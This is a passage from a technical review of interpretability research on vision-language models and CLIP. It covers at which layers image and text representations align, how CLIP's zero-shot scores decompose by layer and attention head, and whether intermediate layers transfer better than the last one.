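To test whether the latents matched what the images showed, the researchers first discarded those active on more than 5% of the images or 0.5% of the original text data. For each of 1,000 images, they then took the three strongest remaining latents and asked GPT-4o whether any of the latents' written descriptions strongly matched something in the picture. As a baseline, they gave the language model the same information as text.

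Around layer 18, a relative depth of about 0.7, the reconstruction error and the number of active latents fell, and the descriptions began to match the images much more often. The researchers conclude that image representations are misaligned with the language model's feature space in earlier layers and gradually move into it.

The frozen design shows what an unchanged language model does with images, but it may not be typical. On GQA, a test of questions about images, the model scored 39.6%, compared with 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose language model was also trained on images.

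### Building an image from a word

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, started from the word instead. They worked mainly with the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an adapter-based model with 34 language-model layers. For a concept such as "Jupiter", the procedure was:

1. Record the word's activation at the chosen layer, averaged over its tokens, and subtract the average activation of 100 other words. The result is the concept vector.
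2. Start with a plain grey image of 448 × 448 pixels and add an adjustable pattern. The pattern is a sum of images at many resolutions, from 8 × 8 pixels to full size.
3. Shift the image randomly, add noise, and run it through the vision encoder and the language model up to the chosen layer.
4. Subtract the average patch activation of a plain grey image from every patch activation, then combine the patches in a weighted average.
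5. Adjust the pattern to increase the cosine similarity between this average and the concept vector. Repeat for 600 steps.

If w is the concept vector, p_i the activation of patch i and b the grey baseline, the quantity to minimise is

loss = −cos(w, Σ α_i (p_i − b)).

The weights α_i are larger for patches that already resemble the concept and for patches near the centre of the image. The random shifts and multiple resolutions are meant to prevent the adversarial patterns that tend to appear when each pixel can be adjusted freely. These patterns look like noise to people and other models but strongly affect the model under study.

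Wybitul and colleagues built images for 105 concepts ("hundreds" in the abstract) at layers 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. The concepts included animals, cities, sports, emotions and famous people. To judge the results, they asked GPT-5 ten times per image to name what was in it in one word. In an easier version, the question included the category, as in "What animal is in the image?" A smaller model checked whether each answer named the target concept.

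When given the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, about 70% of the seasons, half of the activities and 30% of the celebrations at layer 1. It failed on almost all categories at layers 15 and 20, and recognition partially recovered for only a few in the late layers. It failed almost completely on famous people and nationalities at every layer. Without the category, it reliably recognised only animals, at about 45% in layers 1 and 5.

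These percentages come from only four to ten concepts per category. Random guessing among the four seasons would be right a quarter of the time. For animals at layers 25 and 30, scores were about 15 to 25% when the category was given as a hint and 35 to 40% without it, although the hint should have helped. Differences of ten or fifteen points between layers therefore mean little, but guessing cannot explain a score of 45% for animals without a hint.

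Some of the images described the concept in written words instead of showing it. The researchers did not count these images. They still show a link between pixels and a word, but the link is to the word's spelling rather than the thing's appearance.

### From one image to ordinary photographs

The argument for early alignment has four steps:

1. The word "dog" has its own direction at layer 1.
2. Some image produces an activation along that direction.
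3. An independent model recognises a dog in this image.
4. Photographs of dogs therefore produce activations along the same direction.

For animals, the experiment supports every claim up to recognising the dog. The conclusion about photographs needs more evidence, because the procedure searches a huge space of possible images for an extreme case. Suppose the best synthetic image has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with "dog", while photographs of dogs average 0.05 and photographs of cats 0.06. The synthetic image might look like a dog, but the direction would be useless for recognising dogs in photographs.

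Wybitul and colleagues partly filled this gap using photographs of 100 apples and 100 oranges. In Gemma 3, the vector for "apple" was more similar to the apples than to the oranges, and the vector for "orange" was more similar to the oranges. This pattern held in the early and late layers but not in the middle ones, where both vectors were more similar to white noise than to either fruit. In InternVL 3, another adapter-based model, the pattern held at every layer.

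This is direct evidence that ordinary images can match text directions early, but only for two concepts, apples and oranges. Because "orange" is also a colour, a direction for the colour would separate oranges from most apples without any recognition of fruit. Testing pairs that differ less in colour, such as wolves and huskies, would be more convincing.

A failed synthesis is only weak evidence that a concept isn't shared. Wybitul and colleagues point out that the search may have missed a suitable image, so their recognition rates are a lower bound. The gap in Gemma 3's middle layers is an example. Even there, the correct fruit scored higher when the researchers compared the fruit vectors with each photograph's best-matching patch instead of its average patch, so the concept was still present in individual patches.

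### What a text-trained SAE can miss

The argument for late alignment also depends on an intermediate assumption:

1. An SAE trained on text represents the language model's concepts at every layer.
2. Before about layer 18, it reconstructs image tokens poorly, and its strongest latents rarely match the picture.
3. Image tokens therefore do not use the language model's concept directions before that layer.

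Correct measurements can still lead to a wrong conclusion because SAEs miss some concepts, as Klotz and colleagues found with bird attributes in CLIP. An SAE trained on text may do even worse on images, which can differ from text in ways unrelated to the concept.

For instance, suppose "dog" lies at (1, 0, 0) and "cat" at (−1, 0, 0), while dog photographs produce (1, 0, 10) and cat photographs (−1, 0, 10). The third number is 10 for every photograph and 0 for text. An SAE trained on text cannot reproduce it, so the squared error is at least 100 for every photograph. The cosine similarity between a dog photograph and "dog" is only 0.10. Subtracting the part common to all photographs, (0, 0, 10), raises the similarity to 1. Wybitul and colleagues subtract such a baseline before comparing images with words, but the SAE study does not.

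A large common component could explain the poor reconstruction. It is less likely to explain the mismatched descriptions, because the filter removes latents that are active on many images. The descriptions are therefore the best evidence for late alignment.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) also supports the idea that image and text tokens differ in early layers. The study started with SAEs trained on a language model's text activations and continued training them on the activations of an adapter-based model built from it. In the early layers, the SAEs' directions turned more when this training included image tokens than when it included only text tokens. This shows that image tokens fit the text directions poorly overall, but not that every concept direction is missing.

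### Early image tokens and later text

The comparisons so far match an image token at one layer with text at the same layer. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) also compared image tokens with text at other layers. They ran nearly three million short image descriptions through a language model and stored the vectors of individual words in context at eight layers. For each image token, they then found the five most similar stored vectors from any layer.

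The tests covered six existing vision-language models and nine combinations of a vision encoder and a language model, in which both were frozen and only an adapter between them was trained. GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the five words fitted the image. The method gave a fitting word for an average of 68% of image tokens across all models and layers, compared with 24% for the logit lens. In the nine frozen combinations, the share was usually between 60% and 85% at each layer, including the input.

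The standard was lenient, since a word counted even if it was only loosely related or described another part of the image. The stored words also came from descriptions of pictures, so they were more likely to fit a picture than words from a language model's whole vocabulary. That may explain some of the advantage over the logit lens.

Image tokens at the input usually matched text from the middle layers best. In one combination, most of the closest text vectors came from layer 8, and in another they came from layer 16 regardless of the image token's layer. Krojer and colleagues call this the "Mid-Layer Leap". Image tokens also changed little from layer to layer, so most of the change appears to happen in the text representations, which come to resemble the image tokens by the middle layers.

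This could reconcile the late SAE result with early alignment. An SAE for layer 1 represents text as it is at layer 1, when a word's vector contains little information about its context. An image token that resembles text from layer 16 would fit that SAE's features poorly, and would fit an SAE well only at later layers, where the text representations are similar to it. The explanation is plausible because the experiments used similar frozen designs, but Krojer and colleagues did not study Gemma 2.

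This explanation does not fully account for the synthetic images, which matched words at the same layer from layer 1 onwards. The language model may matter here. Krojer and colleagues compared image tokens with the language model's input word vectors and found fitting words for 34 to 62% of tokens in models that used OLMo, but for fewer than 20% in those that used Qwen2. Some language models may therefore have early text directions that an adapter can use more easily.

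### Frozen and jointly trained models

Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 also differ in how much they had learned about images. Gemma 2 was frozen in the SAE experiment, so its early layers could not adapt to image tokens. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Gemma 3's vision encoder stayed frozen during training, but the language model could adapt to the encoder's output. Its early layers could therefore learn to handle image tokens.

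*Too Late to Recall*, a later study by the same group (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025), suggests that this matters. They trained probes to identify the object in a photograph from the hidden states of the tokens in a question about it. In three LLaVA models, the probes did poorly until the middle or late layers. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had much more training on images, they did well at every layer.

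These probes show at which layer information about the object reaches the question, not whether that information lies along a text direction. The questions also depended on the object, so their wording might have revealed some of the information. This cannot explain the whole difference, because the LLaVA models received the same kind of question and still scored poorly in the early layers.

The depth at which images and text share concepts affects how well models recall facts about pictured entities. Language models often recall facts about an entity in their early layers, while processing its name. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% of factual questions correctly when the entity appeared in a picture, while its original language model answered 30% correctly when given the name. Gemma 3 12B scored 40% either way. For three LLaVA models, Venhoff and colleagues gave the original language model the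 entity's name and copied its early MLP outputs into the vision-language model. This recovered 35% of the lost accuracy, compared with 16% when they copied the outputs to random positions.

Training on images does not remove every sign of late alignment. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared images with texts that contained the same information, such as a picture of several objects and a list of their names. For each image token, they found the most similar text token at the same layer. The average similarity rose only slowly with depth, even in Gemma 3 12B. They subtracted no baseline, so a component common to all images could have kept the similarity low in the early layers.

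Nikankin and colleagues also copied image activations from late layers back into earlier ones. Accuracy on questions about images rose by 4.6 points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap to the text versions. They chose the layers that worked best for each task, which makes the gain look larger. Still, the same procedure usually helped less with text, so the late-layer image activations seem easier for the model to use.

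### An experiment to separate the two views

A decisive test would apply both methods to the same model and the same ordinary photographs, covering at least a hundred concepts with similar colours and backgrounds. At each layer, the researcher would subtract the average image activation from the image tokens and the average text activation from the word vectors, then check whether each photograph is most similar to the right word. With a hundred words, chance accuracy is 1%. The test should not fit a map between images and words, because a fitted map could create the match.

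The researcher would also compare each photograph with word vectors from every other layer, apply the text-trained SAE with and without the baseline subtracted, and build synthetic images for the same words. The results at layer 1 would distinguish several possibilities:

| Result at layer 1 | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Word vectors from layer 1 identify the photographs | Ordinary images and words share directions early |
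| Only word vectors from later layers identify them | Image tokens arrive in the form of later text |
| Synthetic images are recognisable, but no word vectors identify the photographs | The synthesis finds unusual images |
| Only a trained probe identifies them | The concept is present, but not along a text direction |

If word vectors from layer 1 worked while the SAE failed on the same activations, the SAE would be missing concepts the activations contain. An SAE trained on both image and text tokens, as in *Line of Sight* (2025), could help explain why, but the SAEs in that study start at layer 8.

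Running the test on Gemma 2 with the language model frozen, and again after training it on images, would separate the effects of the method and the training. If ordinary photographs matched the words at layer 1 only after this training, both sides would be right about the models they studied.

The researcher would also have to test whether the match affects the model's answers. They could replace the "dog" component of the image tokens at layer 1 with an equally large "cat" component, leave everything else unchanged, and ask the model what animal is in the picture. If the answer changed to "cat" much more often than after an equally large change along a random direction, the later layers would be treating the early image direction the same way they treat the word's direction.

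## Which layers CLIP's zero-shot predictions depend on

The image vector CLIP uses for zero-shot predictions comes from the residual stream of the CLS token. Every layer of the image encoder adds to that stream, so one can calculate how much each layer contributes to the score for "cat" or "dog". But this calculation leaves out any effect a layer has on the score by changing what later layers do.

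### Splitting the score by layer

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, worked out the calculation for CLIP models with a ViT. Let z₀ be the CLS token's starting vector, and let a_l and m_l be what the attention step and the MLP of layer l add to it. P is the learned matrix that projects the result into the space shared with text. Leaving normalisation aside, the image vector is

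v = P z₀ + Σ P a_l + Σ P m_l,

where the sums run over all layers. If t_k is the text vector for class k, scaled to length 1, the cosine similarity splits in the same way:

score(k) = (t_k · P z₀ + Σ t_k · P a_l + Σ t_k · P m_l) / ‖v‖.

The length ‖v‖ is the same for every class, so it has no influence on which class wins.

Normalisation complicates this a little. Many versions of CLIP normalise the final CLS vector x before projecting it:

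LN(x) = γ(x − μ)/σ + β.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in x, and γ and β are learned. Since σ depends on all the layers' outputs, the result is no longer a plain sum. Gandelsman and colleagues run the image through the network, record μ and σ, and treat them as constants. They include the factor γ/σ in P and divide the remaining constant equally among the attention terms. The terms then add up to that image's vector, although actually deleting a layer would also change μ and σ.

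A toy encoder has three layers and a CLS vector of three numbers. P keeps the first two numbers and drops the third. The text vector for "cat" is (1, 0) and the one for "dog" is (0, 1). When the input is a photograph of a cat, layer 2 detects whiskers and writes a 1 in the third position. Layer 3 multiplies this number by 0.8 and adds the result to the first position.

| Layer | What it adds | Term for "cat" | Term for "dog" |
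|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 0.3, 0) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.8, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Total | (1.0, 0.3, 1) | 1.0 | 0.3 |

"Cat" scores 1.0 and "dog" scores 0.3. Layer 2 adds zero to both scores, so dropping its term from the sum changes nothing. But if layer 2 were removed while the network processed the image, layer 3 would detect no whiskers and add nothing, and "dog" would outscore "cat" by 0.3 to 0.2.

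A layer's direct effect is the difference its own term makes when the other terms stay fixed. Its indirect effect is the difference it makes by changing the terms of later layers. In the example, layer 2 has no direct effect but determines the prediction indirectly.

### The last four attention layers

Gandelsman and colleagues measured direct effects in 12-, 24- and 32-layer encoders from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. They used mean-ablation, which replaces a term with its average over many images. This keeps the term's average bias toward some classes but removes information about the particular image. Every layer still received its normal input, so indirect effects stayed intact.

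Averaging all the MLP terms lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by 3.2 points in the 12-layer encoder, 1.1 in the 24-layer one and 1.7 in the 32-layer one. Averaging the attention terms of all but the last four layers also had little effect, but accuracy collapsed when the last four were averaged as well. The direct effects are therefore concentrated in the last four attention layers, which are a third of the attention layers in the smallest encoder and an eighth in the largest.

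This does not mean that the 24-layer encoder could manage without its first 20 layers. For one attention head, the contribution to the CLS token is

Σ α_i W z_i,

where z_i is the normalised vector of token i from the layer below, α_i is the weight the CLS token gives it, and W is a learned matrix. Almost all the useful information in these contributions comes from the patches. When Gandelsman and colleagues averaged the part that the CLS token reads from itself, along with all the MLP terms, the 24-layer encoder's accuracy fell only from 75.3% to 73.9%. The patch vectors that the last four layers read are the product of all the layers before them. The last four layers are where most of the information enters the image vector, but earlier layers may have computed much of it.

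Each head's contribution lies in the space CLIP shares between images and text, so text can describe it. Gandelsman and colleagues started with 3,498 short descriptions written by ChatGPT. For each head, their algorithm picks the description whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's output, removes that direction, and repeats. The 24-layer encoder reached 72.8% accuracy when they represented each head in the last four layers using only 60 descriptions and replaced everything else with averages.

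The descriptions for some heads in the last two layers mostly shared a clear theme, such as shapes, colours, textures, letters or numbers of objects. The colour head is further evidence that simple properties persist in CLIP's late layers. Many other heads had no obvious theme, and their descriptions mixed, for example, facial expressions with ceramic patterns.

CLIP often misclassifies water birds photographed on land and land birds photographed on water. Gandelsman and colleagues reduced this error by replacing the contribution of each head whose description concerned places with its average across images. In the 24-layer encoder, this raised accuracy on the worst-affected group of pictures from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten random heads gave 57.7% in the best of five attempts. In the 32-layer encoder, replacing the place-related heads' contributions raised accuracy only from 37.2%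 to 43.3%.

*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) extends the decomposition to CLIP models with a convolutional image encoder. Combining the contributions of neurons and attention heads separated the regions of an image better than either did alone.

### Giving the heads different weights

If only some heads provide what a task needs, the others may interfere. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes a transformer's output as an unweighted sum, so reweighting its terms could improve it. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) tested this on several CLIP-like models.

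The researchers first kept 5% of the heads, about 19 of 384 in a 24-layer OpenCLIP encoder, and set all other terms to zero. One way of choosing heads needed no labels and favoured those whose output correlated with the full image vector, counting only the directions that the class texts span. Separately, they trained a weight for every head, which requires labelled images.

| Dataset | Full model (%) | Random 5% of heads (%) | Selected 5%, no labels (%) | Trained weights (%) |
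|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 54 | 25 | 84 | 97 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 41 | 24 | 57 | 70 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 64 | 34 | 64 | 95 |
| Textures (DTD) | 63 | 29 | 59 | 69 |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 74 | 27 | 69 | 76 |
| Average of ten datasets | 70 | 33 | 73 | 84 |

The selected heads beat the full model on average, but only because of the two digit datasets. On the other eight datasets, they matched the full model twice and did worse six times. Dropping most of the heads helps when the task depends on a narrow property that the rest of the image vector obscures. For ordinary scenes and objects, the unselected heads add useful information.

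The experiment also qualifies the finding that the MLP terms hardly matter. With all the heads but no MLP terms, accuracy averaged 62%, eight points below the full model, and on the scenes it fell from 74% to 59%. Basile and colleagues tested other datasets and set the terms to zero instead of averaging them, which also removed any constant preference for certain classes. How much the MLPs seem to matter therefore depends on how they are removed and possibly on the task.

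ResiDual, the method that gives the paper its name, works inside each head. It finds the head's principal components, the perpendicular directions along which its output varies most, using images from ImageNet. If c_i are these directions and μ is the head's average output, the method replaces the output x with

x′ = Σ λ_i (c_i · (x − μ)) c_i.

Training on labelled images sets the weights λ_i, while the class texts and the rest of the network stay fixed. The full version treats the MLPs the same way. Over the ten datasets, ResiDual raised the OpenCLIP model's average accuracy to 92%, using 43,000 trained parameters. A trained linear map applied to the final image vector reached about the same accuracy (91%) with 590,000.

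On house numbers, it reached 86%, while the linear map reached only 75%. This is probably because adding up the terms can mix signals that nothing can separate afterwards. Suppose one head writes +1 for a "3" and −1 for an "8", while a second head writes a number between −5 and 5 along the same direction, depending on the background. The sum mostly reflects the background, and rescaling it can't separate the two signals. Turning down the second head before the addition recovers the digit.

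Information that helps with classification can therefore be present in the separate terms but hard to find in their sum. Basile and colleagues compared each head's principal components on ImageNet with those on other datasets. Heads in the first layers had nearly the same components on every dataset, but in the last layers only a few heads per dataset had components close to their ImageNet ones. One head in the last layer, associated with descriptions of numbers, was highly active on both digit datasets.

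ResiDual uses labelled training images, so it is not strictly zero-shot classification. It changes only how the layers' outputs enter the final sum. The layers themselves run as before, so its results give no information about indirect effects.

### Replacing layers for real

A test of indirect effects has to change a layer's output and let the later layers respond. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, did this for the MLPs of two 12-layer CLIP encoders. A transcoder is a network that imitates an MLP using a small number of active features. The cross-layer version also draws on features from earlier layers. If z_i are the features computed from the MLP's input at layer i, the imitation of the MLP's output at layer j is

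ŷ_j = Σ z_i W_{i→j}, for all i up to and including j.

In the version used for the results below, each layer's transcoder computes 12,288 features per token and keeps the 128 largest. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained the transcoders on CLIP's normal activations, then replaced the MLPs with them and left the attention steps unchanged. Each transcoder's errors therefore passed into the layers above, including the later transcoders.

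The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent for the encoder with patches of 32 × 32 pixels.

| MLPs replaced | Tokens | CIFAR-100 | COCO | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.7 | 43.1 | 80.4 |
| Layers 11–12 | All | 61.2 | 43.1 | 80.6 |
| Layers 8–12 | All | 62.1 | 43.1 | 80.4 |
| Layers 4–12 | All | 54.8 | 41.3 | 75.4 |
| Layers 1–12 | All | 51.1 | 39.1 | 68.9 |
| Layers 1–12 | Patches only | 51.1 | 38.9 | 68.7 |
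| Layers 1–12 | CLS only | 61.7 | 43.4 | 80.9 |

Replacing the MLPs in CLIP's last five layers barely reduced zero-shot accuracy, while replacing them in all twelve layers reduced it by 11.5 points on ImageNet-100. The loss came through the patch tokens, since replacing the MLPs for the CLS token alone did not reduce accuracy at any depth.

These figures show an indirect effect. The formula for the image vector includes only what the layers add to the CLS token, so the MLPs' outputs for the patches have no direct effect. Yet replacing those outputs with imperfect imitations lowered accuracy by almost 12 points. The errors can have reached the prediction only through later attention steps, which carry information from the patches to the CLS token.

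The early layers look even more important given how well the transcoders imitated each layer. On CIFAR-100, the transcoders captured at least 96% of the variation in the first layer's output, but only about 86% around layers 8 to 10, where they did worst. Replacing layers 8 to 12 still left accuracy intact, and accuracy fell when earlier layers were replaced as well. Small errors in the transcoders' outputs seem to matter more when many later layers build on them.

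But each replacement ran up to the last layer, so starting earlier also meant replacing more layers. Replacing layers 1 to 5 alone would show whether depth or the number of layers causes the drop in accuracy. The drop also depends on the encoder. In the encoder that uses patches of 16 × 16 pixels, replacing all twelve MLPs lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 only from 84.3% to 80.9%.

The results for the CLS token show that a transcoder can imitate those MLPs well enough to replace them. They do not show that CLIP could do without the MLPs, because replacing an essential layer with a perfect copy would also leave the predictions unchanged. The experiment left attention in place, so it does not measure how much the early attention layers matter indirectly.

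Chatzoudis and colleagues also used the transcoders to examine which earlier layers affect the output of the last MLP. Most of the attribution for the patches went to features from the same layer, while attribution for the CLS token was spread over many layers. On ImageNet-100, keeping only the four layers with the most attribution preserved accuracy (80.6%), while removing the layer with the most lowered it from 80.5% to 74.9%.

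The drop is surprisingly large for a single MLP, given that Gandelsman and colleagues lost only 1 to 3 points when they replaced all the MLP terms with their averages. The method of removal may again explain the difference. Dropping a source layer sets its whole contribution to zero, including a constant part that the other contributions may have been balancing. Replacing the contribution with its average would test this, and dropping a random layer would provide a baseline. On CIFAR-100 and COCO, dropping the top layer reduced performance by 1.6 points or less.

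### Text alignment and image detail

Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so it depends on the individual patches. CLIP can segment an image without further training by comparing each patch vector with the class texts, but the results are poor. In *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025) trace part of the problem to the last layers.

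They measured the patches' discriminability at each layer by checking how well the cosine similarity between two patches predicted whether both belonged to the same class. They measured alignment with text by passing each layer's patch vectors through a stripped-down version of the last layer, projecting them into the shared space and counting how often the nearest class text was right.

Alignment rose quickly at first and then levelled off, with only small gains near the end. Discriminability rose through the early layers but dropped sharply later, over layers 10 and 11 in the 12-layer encoder and layers 17 to 23 in a 24-layer encoder. Zhou and colleagues left out the final layer, which segmentation methods usually modify. So the last layers make patches slightly easier to match with words but different regions harder to tell apart.

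The small gains in alignment in late layers may partly result from how alignment is measured, since the measure can underestimate earlier layers for the same reason the logit lens can. The measure of discriminability, which falls, does not have this weakness because it compares the patches only with one another.

Zhou and colleagues link the fall to a few abnormal patch tokens that appear in the middle layers and draw attention from nearly all the others. These tokens have a few very large values and are almost identical across images and positions, with cosine similarities above 0.98. Because the other patches all attend to these nearly constant vectors, they become more alike. The researchers suggest that the abnormal tokens act as a constant correction that helps align the image with text. Replacing them with an average of their neighbours just before the last layer improved segmentation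 slightly, but replacing them earlier made it worse, so the network does seem to rely on them.

Another remedy directly reduces the influence of the late layers. In layers 10 and 11, Zhou and colleagues multiplied the existing stream by 1.1 and each new addition by 0.9, which reduced the additions by about 18% relative to the stream. This raised the average segmentation score (the overlap between predicted and true regions as a percentage of their combined area) on four datasets from 27.5 to 28.1. Rescaling layer 9 as well reduced the gain to 0.2 points.

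Replacing the abnormal tokens and using the most discriminating attention heads brought the score to 28.9, and adding the reweighting raised it to 29.2. The late layers therefore do some harm to segmentation, but weakening them undoes only a small part of that harm. On a wider set of eight benchmarks, the three changes together improved three existing methods by 2.2 to 3.5 points.

This late loss of boundaries need not hurt the classification of whole images. Patches that no longer mark a dog's outline can still give the CLS token evidence that a dog is somewhere in the picture. Sanghavi found a similar loss when probing a ViT trained on labels, so training with text is probably not the only cause.

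### A shortcut from the middle layers

Another approach is to bypass the last layers rather than weaken them. *CoPatch* (An, Kang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a task in which the model has to find the object that a phrase describes, such as the woman in the middle of a group. CLIP's image vector is badly suited to this task because, by the last layer, it contains almost no information about where things are. When An and colleagues compared images with the same objects in different places, the similarity of CLIP's vectors fell with depth, then jumped to nearly 1 at the last layer. DINO, which was trained without text, showed no such jump.

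The shortcut takes the patch vectors from a middle layer, applies CLIP's final normalisation and projection, and compares each patch with the phrase to map where the image matches it. A separate segmentation network proposes object outlines, CLIP ranks them in the usual way, and the map is then used to reorder the best candidates.

An and colleagues had to reverse the sign of the patch vectors because the map otherwise came out inverted. The middle layers thus contain useful information about position and content, but not in the form the output step requires.

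The full method improved on earlier ones by 2 to 7 points of overlap (1 to 7 in a later version of the paper). The score rose from 51.6 to 55.6 on RefCOCOg, a widely used test set, but fell from 45.2 to 43.0 on part of another. The earlier method in these comparisons used a different network to propose outlines, and An and colleagues also changed how they encode the phrase, so the middle layers may account for only part of the gains.

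### Layers missing from the text encoder

CLIP's predictions also depend on the layers of its text encoder, which produces the class vectors. In *Reclaiming Lost Text Layers for Source-Free Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that deleting a middle layer of that encoder can improve results on unfamiliar kinds of image. They tested CLIP on satellite images, chest X-rays, and images of diseased crops and skin lesions. These tests were few-shot rather than zero-shot, because in each task they fine-tuned CLIP on one labelled image from each of five classes.

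With the best layer deleted, accuracy averaged 56.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning with all the layers reached about 56.0% in another of the paper's comparisons, so the average benefit was small, and it came from crops and satellite images. Accuracy on skin lesions did not change, and on X-rays it fell slightly, to 21.6%. The best layer also differed between datasets, and finding it required a search. Deleting a badly chosen layer reduced the average to 50.7%.

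Zhang and colleagues argue that the layer is useful but that the model fails to use it. As evidence, they emphasised the layer instead of deleting it, by mixing its output t_i into the final text vector t:

t′ = 0.8 t + 0.2 t_i.

Mixing in t_i gave 56.7%, 0.4 points more than deletion. That difference is weak support for the argument, and the two changes are not exact opposites. Deletion removes what one layer adds, along with its effects on later layers. The vector t_i contains the output of that layer and every layer below it, so the benefit of mixing it in may come from the earlier layers.

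Zhang and colleagues have better evidence about the cause. They compared ImageNet with ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of object in other styles, on the 200 classes the two share. The full text encoder worked best on ImageNet, but deleting its layer 7 improved accuracy on ImageNet-R. The class names were the same, so the difference must have come from the images. They infer that unfamiliar images produce vectors that no longer fit the text encoder's output, and that the image encoder is the part that needs repair.

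They therefore reuse the layers during fine-tuning. They add a module that combines the outputs of all the layers in both encoders and passes the result through the text encoder. Training then moves the image vector towards the text encoder's output, and the module is not needed after training. Average accuracy rose to 58.2%, a larger gain than from either deleting or emphasizing layers. The full text encoder again worked better than any version with a layer missing.

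## Whether changes across depth explain transfer

Bypassing or weakening CLIP's last layers helps with some tasks, and other encoders also have earlier layers that work better on new data than the last one. How concepts change across depth might therefore explain how well a network transfers. But a middle layer can work well for other reasons, and the evidence for good middle layers comes from several different kinds of test.

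### Several tests called zero-shot

CLIP's zero-shot classification compares an image with class texts and uses no training images from the test dataset. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization* (Uselis and Oh, 2025; "OOD" means "out of distribution") uses "zero-shot" for a classifier trained on labelled images from one distribution and tested on another, such as noisy versions of the same kinds of picture. The classes stay the same, and the method uses no text. Other researchers train a linear probe on labelled images from each new dataset, which tests transfer but is not zero-shot in either sense.

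| Test | What the classifier uses | What changes at test time |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's zero-shot classification | Texts for the classes | The dataset |
| Zero-shot classification under distribution shift | Labelled images from the old distribution | Style, noise or the mix of groups |
| Linear probing on a new dataset | Labelled images from the new dataset | Nothing, but the dataset may be new to the encoder |
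| Zero-shot detection of unfamiliar images | Texts for the familiar classes | Some images belong to none of the classes |

A layer can do well on one test and badly on another, because a trained probe can find concepts that CLIP's text matching misses.

### Strong features a few layers from the end

In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a family of encoders contrastively, like CLIP, on 5.4 billion image–text pairs and then on videos. The largest has 50 layers and 1.9 billion parameters. They froze it and attached trainable components to one layer at a time. They did the same with two other large encoders, DINOv2 and AIMv2 (whose training included captioning).

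Some intermediate layers of Perception Encoder came close to AIMv2 on language tasks and to DINOv2 on spatial tasks such as depth estimation. In most cases, performance then fell steeply towards the last layer, though it fell less on tasks that resembled the contrastive training.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned the encoder together with a small network that connected one of its layers to a frozen language model. Caption scores can exceed 100, while the other scores are percentages.

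| Layer connected | Text, charts and documents | Captions | Questions about images | Questions about videos | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 65.5 | 112.8 | 75.4 | 53.9 | 76.9 |
| 47 | 65.9 | 115.7 | 76.6 | 54.1 | 78.1 |
| 50 (last) | 56.6 | 116.7 | 76.5 | 53.7 | 75.9 |

Layer 47's lead over the last layer comes entirely from questions about text, charts and documents. Without them, the last layer would average 82.3, compared with 82.1 for layer 47. The last layer was also the best of the three for captions. Layer 47 is near the end of the network, at a relative depth of 0.94, rather than in the middle.

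These experiments do not use CLIP's zero-shot rule. For zero-shot classification, Perception Encoder pools the output of its last layer and reaches 85.4% on ImageNet. Bolya and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns general features and then needs several layers to turn them into the single image vector that contrastive training requires. They estimate that about six layers do this in a 24-layer version. If so, the same layers that make zero-shot classification possible hurt performance on other tasks.

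### Classifiers trained before the shift

Uselis and Oh used frozen, publicly available networks, mainly ResNets and ViTs. At each layer they trained a linear classifier on images from the original distribution, then compared the best earlier layer with the last layer, meaning the activations that feed the network's own classifier.

The largest gains were on datasets in which some groups of images are rare in training. Waterbirds, for example, contains few water birds on land, and CelebA, a set of portraits, contains few blond men. Each score is the lowest accuracy among a dataset's groups.

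| Dataset | Network | Last layer (%) | Best earlier layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 79.4 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 56.0 | 82.0 |
| MultiCelebA | ResNet-18 | 20.8 | 46.0 |

The gains were much smaller for other kinds of shift. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise or other damage, earlier layers improved average accuracy by 2 to 5 points, depending on the network. On the damaged version of CIFAR-100, the gain was 3 points for a ResNet-18 and 1 point for a ViT. For changes of style, the gain ranged from 2 points on silhouettes to 0.3 points on ImageNet-R.

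Uselis and Oh also trained classifiers on labelled images from the new distribution. With plenty of these images, the best earlier layer of a ViT scored 1.3 points higher than the last layer on damaged CIFAR-10 images and 0.2 points lower on CIFAR-100. In the Waterbirds network, the last layer scored 93.9% and the one below it 94.0%, so the last layer still contained the information needed to recognise the birds. The classifier trained on the original images had used features that stopped working when the mix of groups changed.

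The zero-shot results also depend on some labelled images from the new distribution, which Uselis and Oh used to choose the layer but not to train the classifiers. The best layer varied between datasets, so someone without such images would not know which layer to use.

To explain the gains, Uselis and Oh measured how far new images of a group lie from its training images at each layer:

sensitivity = |1 − D(training, new) / D(training, training)|,

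where D is the average squared distance between images in the two sets. If D is 10 among the training images and 12 between training and new images, the sensitivity is 0.2. For rare groups, sensitivity was higher at the last layer than at earlier ones, so Uselis and Oh suggest that intermediate layers are more robust to the shift.

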